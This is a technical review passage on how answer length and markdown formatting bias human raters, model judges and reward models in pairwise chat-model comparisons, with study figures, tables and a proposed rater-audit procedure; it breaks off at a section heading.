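# Response length and formatting as confounders in pairwise comparisons of chat models

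## Testing whether human raters favour long and formatted answers

### Votes on a live leaderboard

Developers often rank chat models by showing a person or another model two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Longer answers and answers with headings, bold text and lists tend to win such comparisons. A new version of a model may therefore win more often because it presents its answers differently, even if what they say is no better.

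Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives some of the plainest figures on how people judge long answers. SEAL Showdown is a public ranking of chat models, based on votes from people who use Scale AI's chat application for their own purposes. The application occasionally shows them two answers to their latest message and asks which is better. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival wins 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter wins 20% (a token is a word or part of a word). Scale AI runs the site and is the only source for these figures. Its policy is not to share the votes behind the ranking, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

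Those two percentages do not add up to 100, probably because of ties. Users can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, both are good, or both are bad. If it makes no difference which side of the screen an answer is on, about 13% of the votes at that length gap are ties. The longer answer's win rate is 67% if ties count as zero, 73.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 77% if ties are excluded. The 67% is comparable with a figure from another leaderboard only if that figure treats ties the same way.

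Two other features of the set-up also affect the votes. First, one answer always comes from the model the user was already talking to, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model. The comparison is not neutral, because the user chose that model and it may well have written the earlier replies in the conversation. To turn votes into a ranking, the company fits a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor affects the vote, and it therefore includes a term for being in-flow. Second, both answers stream onto the screen side by side, and users favoured the slower one. The company guesses that users take a long wait as a sign of hard thinking, but acknowledges that something unmeasured may explain the pattern instead. Longer answers also tend to take longer to stream, so the regression has to separate the effect of length from that of waiting time.

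The win-rate curve is observational too, since nobody assigned answer lengths at random. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site, so the 67% figure also reflects anything else those models did well.

To measure how much presentation affected the ranking, the company re-estimated it with one feature at a time held equal, and then with all of them held equal. A model's rank here is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

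| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
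| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

Controlling for length changes the top ranks most. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from 1st to 4th and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while GPT-5 Chat rises from 2nd to 1st. Controlling for markdown (the plain-text code for headings, bold and lists) moves only one model far, OpenAI's o3, which climbs from 9th to 5th. Scale AI fed its interface each model's raw output, and o3 often returned text without markdown, so its plain text was compared with formatted answers from other models. When all three features are controlled together, o3 returns to 9th because the other two controls lower its rank. A jump under a single control is therefore weak evidence about a model, but it is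 a reason to check that two versions both send markdown before comparing them.

About 60% of these voters took part in three comparisons or fewer, and 88.6% had a college education. Most of their prompts were everyday conversation, while 12.4% involved coding and 4.0% involved reasoning.

### Answers with known errors

Leaderboard votes don't show whether a voter who picked the longer answer made a mistake, because nobody has established which answer was right. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by deliberately including errors in some answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. Six answers were about 100 words long and six were about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing seriousness, and two contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner.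 Wu and Aji then checked and edited the answers by hand.

The judges were 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. Two models also judged the same material, and GPT-4, one of the two, favoured long answers the most. The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 100-point gap means the higher-rated side has an expected score of about 64%.

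| Answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar errors | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short answers with none (970), which implies an expected score of about 58% for the long answers. The errors were obvious. For example, one of these answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The experts preferred the short correct answers, and their ratings imply an expected score of about 69% for them.

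Wu and Aji describe the experts as the judges least biased towards length, based on how votes divided between longer and shorter answers. In their Elo table, however, averaged over the six kinds of answer, the long version leads the short one by about 154 points among the experts and only about 93 among the crowd. Some of this difference is an artefact, because erratic voting pulls all the crowd's ratings towards the starting value of 1000, and the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairings, or roughly 33 appearances for each kind of answer. It is safer to conclude only that the experts noticed serious errors and let them outweigh length, but it is unclear whether they cared less about length itself.

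There is a second reason to doubt the experts' judgments. In a further round, the two researchers asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the experts rated the long correct answer 1180 and the short correct answer 1040, while the crowd rated them 1056 and 963. Neither answer contained a factual error, so raters judging only accuracy had little reason to prefer one, and length seems to have influenced the accuracy ratings. Even on accuracy alone, the crowd rated short correct answers (963) barely higher than short answers with several major errors (955).

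Programming answers allow a stricter test because raters can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) labelled 517 ChatGPT answers to questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. They found errors in 52% and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary text in 77%. The model was GPT-3.5, so those rates are out of date, but the paper's user study still matters. In it, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT answers with the accepted human ones, 56 pairs in all. The researchers gave both answers the same fonts and code formatting and let participants search the web and run the code.

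In this study's main result, participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated it more correct, more concise and more useful, although people often cite the study as proof that readers fall for wordy wrong answers. When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. But ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 63% of the ChatGPT answers preferred by someone who ignored correctness would also have been wrong. Participants preferred ChatGPT only about twenty times, so the difference could be due to chance. The better evidence of a problem is that participants missed the error in 39% of wrong answers, even though they spent an average of about four minutes per question and could test the code. Seven of the twelve participants blamed explanations that seemed logical and comprehensive.

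Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested a different surface property, confidence of tone. They gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers to mark errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers separately marked a subset of the answers themselves. The crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones. The crowd workers' rate was therefore about a fifth of the researchers' for ordinary answers, less than a tenth for assertive ones and more than half for cautious ones.

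The crowd raters also missed padding. Hosking and colleagues found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while the crowd found it in 1.2%. For answers written in complex language, the figures were 15.2% and 3.2%. This may be the paper's most useful result on length, because it means that a confident style can hide repetition, which ought to count against a long answer. Some caution is warranted because the researchers knew their hypothesis when they marked the answers, as they more or less admit, and with about 60 answers per tone, a few disagreements would shift the percentages. However, the gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive answers is too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

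### Changing the presentation and nothing else

The cleanest test would change only an answer's length or markdown, show people the two versions side by side in random order and let them choose. No such experiment on headings or bold text with human voters appears to exist from 2025 or 2026. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came close for length and lists in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them back, so that both versions had been rewritten. They tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness this way. For each feature, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs, allowed ties and took the majority.

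Across the five features taken together, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated version (average correlation −0.12), but lists were the exception. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and that reward models (models trained to score answers) preferred it at the same rate as people, so people seem to have picked the list in a large majority of pairs. In ordinary preference data, where the two answers also differ in other ways, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that a feature stands out more when the answers are otherwise the same. If so, a rewriting test will overstate how much lists matter in everyday votes.

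Even here, the answers differ in more than length. In the sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for length, the longer version of a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise adds jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day and cortisol, and its prose is noticeably stiffer. Voters may be reacting to the stiffness or the added detail rather than the length. The sample pair for lists isolates formatting better, since the content is much the same with numbers inserted, but the numbered items run on in a single line, so the pair doesn't show how people react to a screen full of headings. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

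### Who the raters are

How far these findings apply depends on who is voting. In the study by Wu and Aji, crowd workers and experts barely agreed beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.08, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement). However, the experts had degrees and good English but no special knowledge of the questions' subjects. Subject knowledge may help less than one would hope. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how well programmers knew a topic and whether they overlooked an error, although with twelve participants they could have detected only a strong link.

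Individual users may also differ from the average user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used an early public set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous chat models. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, then correlated each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which fits one strength number per chat model to all the votes at once. They conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

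The data support that conclusion only weakly. The votes covered 20 models, so someone with 25 votes saw each model two or three times. A Bradley-Terry fit on so few votes is unstable, because a model that won both its comparisons looks unbeatable. The same votes give 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by the other, and a real difference in taste should not depend that much on the method. A simple check would be to split each person's votes in half and see whether the two rankings agree. If they don't, that person's disagreement with the crowd is not evidence of different taste. The researchers do show that a user's topics and writing style help to predict that user's ranking, with an error 35% lower than guessing the average for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry. However, they measured this on the same 18 held-out users they had used to tune their models.

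Gârbacea and colleagues also studied how people phrase their questions, not how long they like the answers to be. Their data therefore cannot show whether a mild average preference for longer answers combines some users who want every detail with others who want two lines.

### When preferring the longer answer is no mistake

Much of this evidence could also mean that raters want detail and structure, which longer answers often have more of. One programmer who talked to Kabir and colleagues said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." The scoring instructions in *Style Over Substance* listed "level of detail" among the criteria, so raters who rewarded detail were following them, and a 50-word answer does contain less than a 100-word one. In Hosking and colleagues' data, crowd ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem, which is roughly how a sensible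 reader would behave.

Whether it makes sense to prefer longer answers depends partly on what the extra text contains. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two researchers annotated 500 answers from ten models, span by span. About 21% of the content was additional information and 11.5% was explanation, which some readers will want. Another 18% was irrelevant and about 5% was conversational filler, which few will want. Raters who can't check the content therefore have a reasonable chance of getting a better answer by choosing the longer one, but those who can check it would do better to judge the content itself.

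The charitable account, that raters like detail, works well for preferences between two correct answers. It does not explain why crowd workers rated an incorrect answer about drinking ten cups of coffee a day above a short correct one, and still less why raters called the longer of two error-free answers more accurate. In both cases, raters seem to have relied on length instead of checking the answers.

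### Auditing one's own raters

The studies above suggest a procedure that a small team can run in a week or two.

1. For every vote, record the tokens, headings, bold elements and list items in both answers, the side each appeared on, and whether a tie meant "both good" or "both bad". Randomise the sides. If the product allows it, show both complete answers at the same moment, which removes loading time as an influence and saves having to correct for it.

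2. Sort the votes by length difference and plot the win rate in each bin, with ties drawn separately. Then draw the plot again using only comparisons between the two versions under test, since a curve pooled over many models mixes length with model strength. A slope here is a reason to go on to the next step. It does not yet show that anyone made an error.

3. Build a set of pairs of known correctness, as Wu and Aji did, with a correct and a flawed answer to each question, each in a long and a short version, and slip them in among the ordinary comparisons. The pair to watch is the short correct answer against the long wrong one. To tell a 58% preference from a coin toss takes about 300 independent votes. For 69%, about 50 are enough. Several votes from one rater, or on one question, are worth less than the same number of separate ones.

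4. Include pairs in which both answers are correct and only the length differs, and ask for accuracy and overall preference as separate questions.

5. Read the results of steps 3 and 4 together. Raters who prefer the longer of two correct answers, rate them equally accurate, and still pick the short correct answer over the long wrong one have a taste for detail, and whether to respect it is a product decision. Raters who pick the long wrong answer are missing errors, and their votes for a wordier new version carry little information about whether it is better. They need more time, better means of checking, or replacement by people who know the subject.

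## Testing whether a model judge favours them too

Many teams use a model judge, a language model asked to pick the better answer, in place of human raters because it is cheap and fast. It is also easier to test because, unlike a person, it doesn't remember answers from earlier comparisons. It can therefore compare the same two answers repeatedly, in either order or with a paragraph added.

### How the test works

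In the simplest test, the tester takes one answer and writes a second version with the same content but more words, or with added headings, bold text and lists. Because only the presentation differs, the right verdict is a tie. The tester shows the judge each pair twice with the order swapped, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The share of verdicts for the altered version minus the share for the original gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference.

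A judge's preference between equally good answers may be too weak to override a real difference in quality. To test this, the tester takes pairs with a known better answer, pads the worse one or adds formatting to it, and counts how many correct verdicts become wrong. Some verdicts change with any rewording, so the tester should also try a neutral paraphrase and count the verdicts that go from wrong to right. Only the excess of newly wrong verdicts over this background is evidence of bias.

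A judge that simply favours short answers would do well on that second test, since the padded answer is always the wrong choice. The reverse test detects this bias by cutting a complete answer short and checking whether the judge still picks the complete version. A sound judge should pass both tests, because it disregards filler and detects missing content.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether model judges favour filler. They took answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded list before the original, so each item appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model usually preferred the padded answer, while GPT-4 usually did not. Repetition is easy to detect, though, so a judge that passes this test may still favour less obvious padding.

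### Filler, truncation and markdown in five judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran both the filler test and its reverse on five models. For the filler test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to elaborate without adding new facts. Three judges preferred the longer answer: Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer (−0.12).

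With 50 pairs, the margin of error on these scores can reach about 0.28 either way. The preference for length is therefore clear for Llama and Gemini Pro and borderline for Flash. Claude preferred the shorter answer by a net six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless it called nearly all the others ties. The material is also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by actual length, so in those pairs the original counted as the longer answer. The scores therefore measure a judge's preference for longer text, which is not quite the same as a preference for filler.

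For the reverse test, he cut 25 thorough answers at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length. The five judges' accuracy in picking the complete answer ranged from 0.88 (Llama) to 1.00 (both Gemini models and Claude). That rules out a crude preference for brevity, even in Claude, but not a mild one, because an answer missing more than half its text is an easy case. A harder test would remove only one necessary step. The dataset always lists the complete answer first, so anyone reusing it should swap the order.

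Markdown had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama and, arguably, GPT-4o. Each judge compared the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. It depended heavily on the type of prompt. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). An average over mixed prompts can therefore hide a strong bias on the prompts a team cares about.

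Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025, so the judges are now old. Some of the model names he used were aliases that the provider can switch to a newer version without notice. A team that relies on a model judge should specify the exact version and repeat the test whenever that version changes.

### Making the worse answer longer or prettier

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured whether presentation can overturn a correct verdict. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases and starts from 500 pairs of answers for each, all with a human verdict on which answer is better. To test length and formatting, they had a model rewrite the worse answer to be longer or more heavily formatted, and the better answer to be less so. When testing biases other than length, they kept only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice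 as long as the better one, so that length would not drive the result.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked every rewritten pair, and the researchers dropped those where its verdict no longer matched the original human one. This left 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. The filter removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better, but it also removes pairs in which presentation misled Gemini. The remaining pairs are therefore probably too easy, especially for judges that resemble Gemini.

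The table gives each judge's accuracy on the original pairs in the length test, then the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite. The last two rows are reward models.

| Judge | Accuracy before rewriting | Overturned by length | Overturned by formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
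| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 84.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 84.5% | 38.2% | 35.2% |

Newer judges are far less swayed by length than GPT-3.5 was, but they differ widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, yet length overturned nearly three times as many of o4-mini's correct verdicts. The same holds for the two reward models. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will perform when the worse answer is longer.

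These percentages overstate the loss of accuracy for the strongest judges, because some verdicts changed from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of more than 21 points.

Reward models usually score one answer at a time, which allows a simpler test design. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) took about 1,300 prompts and produced a correct and an incorrect answer to each. In most cases they used the same model for both, so that the answers would differ in substance and not in writing habits. They then made three versions of each answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives a three-by-three grid for each prompt.

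| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, detailed with markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

A reward model passes a cell if it scores the correct answer higher. In the easy cells the correct answer also has the more elaborate presentation, and in the hard cells the wrong answer does. A model indifferent to style would be about equally accurate in the easy, normal and hard cells. A model that always chose the more elaborate answer, regardless of correctness, would get 100% of the easy cells, about half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones. A model that always chose the plainer answer would show the reverse, so the grid also detects a bias toward brevity. Both models would average 50%, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy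 matters more than the average.

The best reward models of 2024 averaged around 70%, but Liu and colleagues report that a leading Skywork model scored only 46.6% on the hard cells, slightly worse than guessing. The test is severe because, in the chat questions, the concise correct answer had about 40 tokens and the detailed wrong one about 400, a gap that two versions of the same product would rarely show. The design is still in use. *AdaJudge* (2026), which proposes a way to train reward models, describes the same grid and the same three accuracies.

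Reward models have improved since then, but formatting still overturns many of their correct verdicts. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, formatting such as bold text and headings overturned 46.8% of the correct verdicts of an earlier Skywork model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 20.4% of those of its successor, built on a Llama of the same size. The researchers attribute the improvement to larger and cleaner preference data.

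### Comparing judge scores with measured ability

Tests on altered answers don't show whether bias distorts a whole ranking. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined this by comparing a judge's scores with results on questions that have known answers. SOS-Bench, their collection of 19 existing benchmarks, has about 152,000 test items in total and scores models separately on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took the judge's scores from Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4.

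They took three small models and scored each before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model towards answers that judges prefer.

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

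Magpie's win rate more than doubled while its knowledge score fell. Its safety score rose by five points, so the judge was rewarding more than an improvement in style. The changes in instruction following are all smaller than the margin of error. Still, someone who saw only the win rates would think all three models had become much better and would not know that all three had lost some knowledge.

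The abstract goes further and claims that judge preferences do not correlate with these measures. But in the paper's comparison of eight leading models on public leaderboards, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with two leaderboards based on known answers, and at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena. With eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one. Low agreement can also mean that the judge rewards a real merit, such as a clear explanation, that a test of facts doesn't measure.

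Feuer and colleagues tested a judge more directly by altering all of one model's answers, one type of change at a time, and recording how much its score fell. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, although the rewriting model was told to keep every factual claim, and an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter model responding to difficult questions and probably contained errors already, so one more may have changed few verdicts. Extreme compression may also have removed useful explanation. Even with those allowances, using a judge that penalises brevity almost five times as much as a serious error is a bad way to decide whether a terser model is better.

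The researchers also asked judges to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately. Across models, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The researchers take this as a sign that style drives the verdict, but a judge that already prefers an answer could equally be raising its style rating to match. Unlike these ratings, the altered answers can distinguish between the two explanations, because the researchers chose what to change in them.

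### Instructions, repeated questions and retraining

The easiest remedy is to change how the judge is asked. Soumik compared several strategies on 400 pairs with human votes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. In one, the judge compared each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Another gave the judge a rubric of accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A third required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and a combined strategy used all three. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human vote. Its last two columns give the results of repeating the filler test, where a positive score means a preference for the longer answer.

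| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapped | Rubric | Analysis first | Combined | Filler score, plain | Filler score, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
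| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

The combined strategy gained 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama, and almost nothing for the other two. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gains for Claude and Flash remain significant in both of the paper's statistical analyses. But the strategy also strengthened the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. Asking for analysis without the rubric also raised the filler score for every judge except Gemini Pro, whose score did not change. With 50 pairs, the individual shifts are uncertain, but there is no sign that either strategy reduces the preference for longer answers. The rubric may make the bias worse, because its criteria include completeness and depth, which longer answers appear to have.

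Part of the gain in agreement also has nothing to do with quality, because swapping the order produces more ties and so more matches with the human votes. Humans called 24% of these pairs ties, while four of the five judges did so for only 3% or 4% under the plain prompt. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, a set of about 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Swapping lowered every judge's score there by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Asking for analysis first was the most useful strategy on LLMBar. It raised Claude from 74% to 87%, and GPT-4o, Llama and Flash by three or four points each. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but a strong bias remained.

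None of these prompts includes an instruction to disregard presentation. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction on newer judges, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 15 rewritten versions of each of 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions change only the style, for example by making an idea wordy, grand or overconfident. Others remove substance, add it or introduce a flaw, and a few change both style and substance. The judge scores each idea on its own instead of comparing two.

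One measure is how often a judge scores a good idea in plain language above a weak idea in persuasive language. Four general-purpose judges did so in 55.4% of cases on average. When the researchers told them to consider the influence of style before scoring, the figure rose only to 57.1%. Equal scores count as failures, so the judges didn't necessarily prefer the weak idea in all the remaining cases. Style alone moved the scores by 0.57 points on average without the instruction and 0.58 with it.

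The instruction had opposite effects on two of the models, which the averages don't show. When the judges had no background literature to consult, it raised the larger Qwen model's success rate from 63% to 85% but made its scores more sensitive to style. It made DeepSeek's scores less sensitive to style but lowered its success rate from 75% to 53%. DeepSeek seems to have evened out its scores without getting better at recognising substance. Anyone who adds "ignore length and formatting" to a prompt should check that the judge can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

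Training works better, at least on the benchmark it targets. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to identify the style of each idea and pass a warning to the judge. This raised the average success rate to 89.9% but reduced the effect of style on scores only to 0.50. Zhou and colleagues retrained judges on examples in which a tempting but wrong answer had the biasing feature. After this training, bias overturned 9.3% of one reward model's correct verdicts, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training.

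The retrained model judged 77.2% of the original pairs correctly, but 83.7% after bias was added. Adding a distraction should not make the task easier. In the training examples and most of the test, the answer with the biasing feature was the wrong one, so the model may have learned to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. The truncation test or the easy cells of the RM-Bench grid would show whether it now marks down good answers for being long.

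### Why agreement with human votes is not enough

Developers often justify a model judge by its agreement with people. If people choose the longer answer in two thirds of pairs, a program that always picks the longer answer will agree with them two thirds of the time without assessing the content. Scale AI's voters chose the longer answer about that often when the length gap was large. The five judges in Soumik's study agreed with human votes between 58% and 71% of the time. The two sets of votes are different and can't be compared directly, but agreement in this range doesn't prove that a judge is assessing substance. A judge can even increase its agreement by copying the voters' bias.

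A more informative check is to split the human votes by whether the longer or shorter answer won, and report the judge's agreement for each group. The same split works for formatting. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of the votes won by longer answers and 45% of those won by shorter ones favours length more than they do. If its agreement is similar in both groups, it may still share their bias, which you can only detect with pairs where the better answer is known.

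Judges seem to favour markdown more than people do, although the evidence is thin. Soumik and one volunteer looked at 30 of his pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Leaving out ties, four of the five judges chose it between 83% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it as often as the two people did. Soumik had designed the study, and he and the volunteer agreed on barely half the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, found that people favoured lists about as strongly as reward models did. Whether a judge overvalues formatting may therefore depend on the kind of formatting and on the readers. A team can check this for its own product by giving the same pairs to its users and its judge.

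## Why preference training makes answers longer

Developers usually train a chat model on preferences in stages. They fine-tune it on example answers, collect pairwise comparisons of its answers, and train a reward model to predict the judges' choices. They then use reinforcement learning to make the chat model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the chat model close to its starting point, they add a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its token probabilities have moved. If judges tend to prefer long answers, the reward model can learn to score long answers higher, and reinforcement learning can then make the chat model's answers longer.

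In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models on human comparisons of summaries. The trained models wrote longer summaries, so part of their advantage could have come from length. To control for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the votes, with the logarithm of the two summaries' length ratio as an input, and then set that input to zero to estimate preferences at equal length. The share of votes for their models over human-written summaries fell by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length therefore explained only a small part of the result, though summaries are short by design and chat answers have much more room to grow.

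### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how preference training affects answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer treated as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers and was instructed to be unhelpful when writing the worse one.

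To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide. They calculated the change in average reward within each bin, then averaged those changes across the bins. This gives the reward gain at a fixed length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
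| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because answers grew so much that few from before and after PPO fall in the same length bin. A stronger KL penalty kept the average to 120 tokens, which increased the overlap, and the share was then 15%. Stack looks better partly because its answers had little room to grow. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, and the average after PPO was at that limit.

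These shares describe the reward model's score, and a reader might divide the gain differently. When an answer improves by adding a missing step, it also moves to a longer bin, so the method attributes the improvement to length.

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. The reward was highest at a target length and fell in proportion to the distance from it. They then used a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI models to measure win rates against the model before PPO.

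| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts per setting, differences of one or two points are well within chance, so the learned reward models did no better than a length target. The last row is evidence that the judges did not simply prefer long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer still, but the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. Some of the improvement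 may therefore have been real, even though the reward was based only on length.

### Why the reward model is the main source

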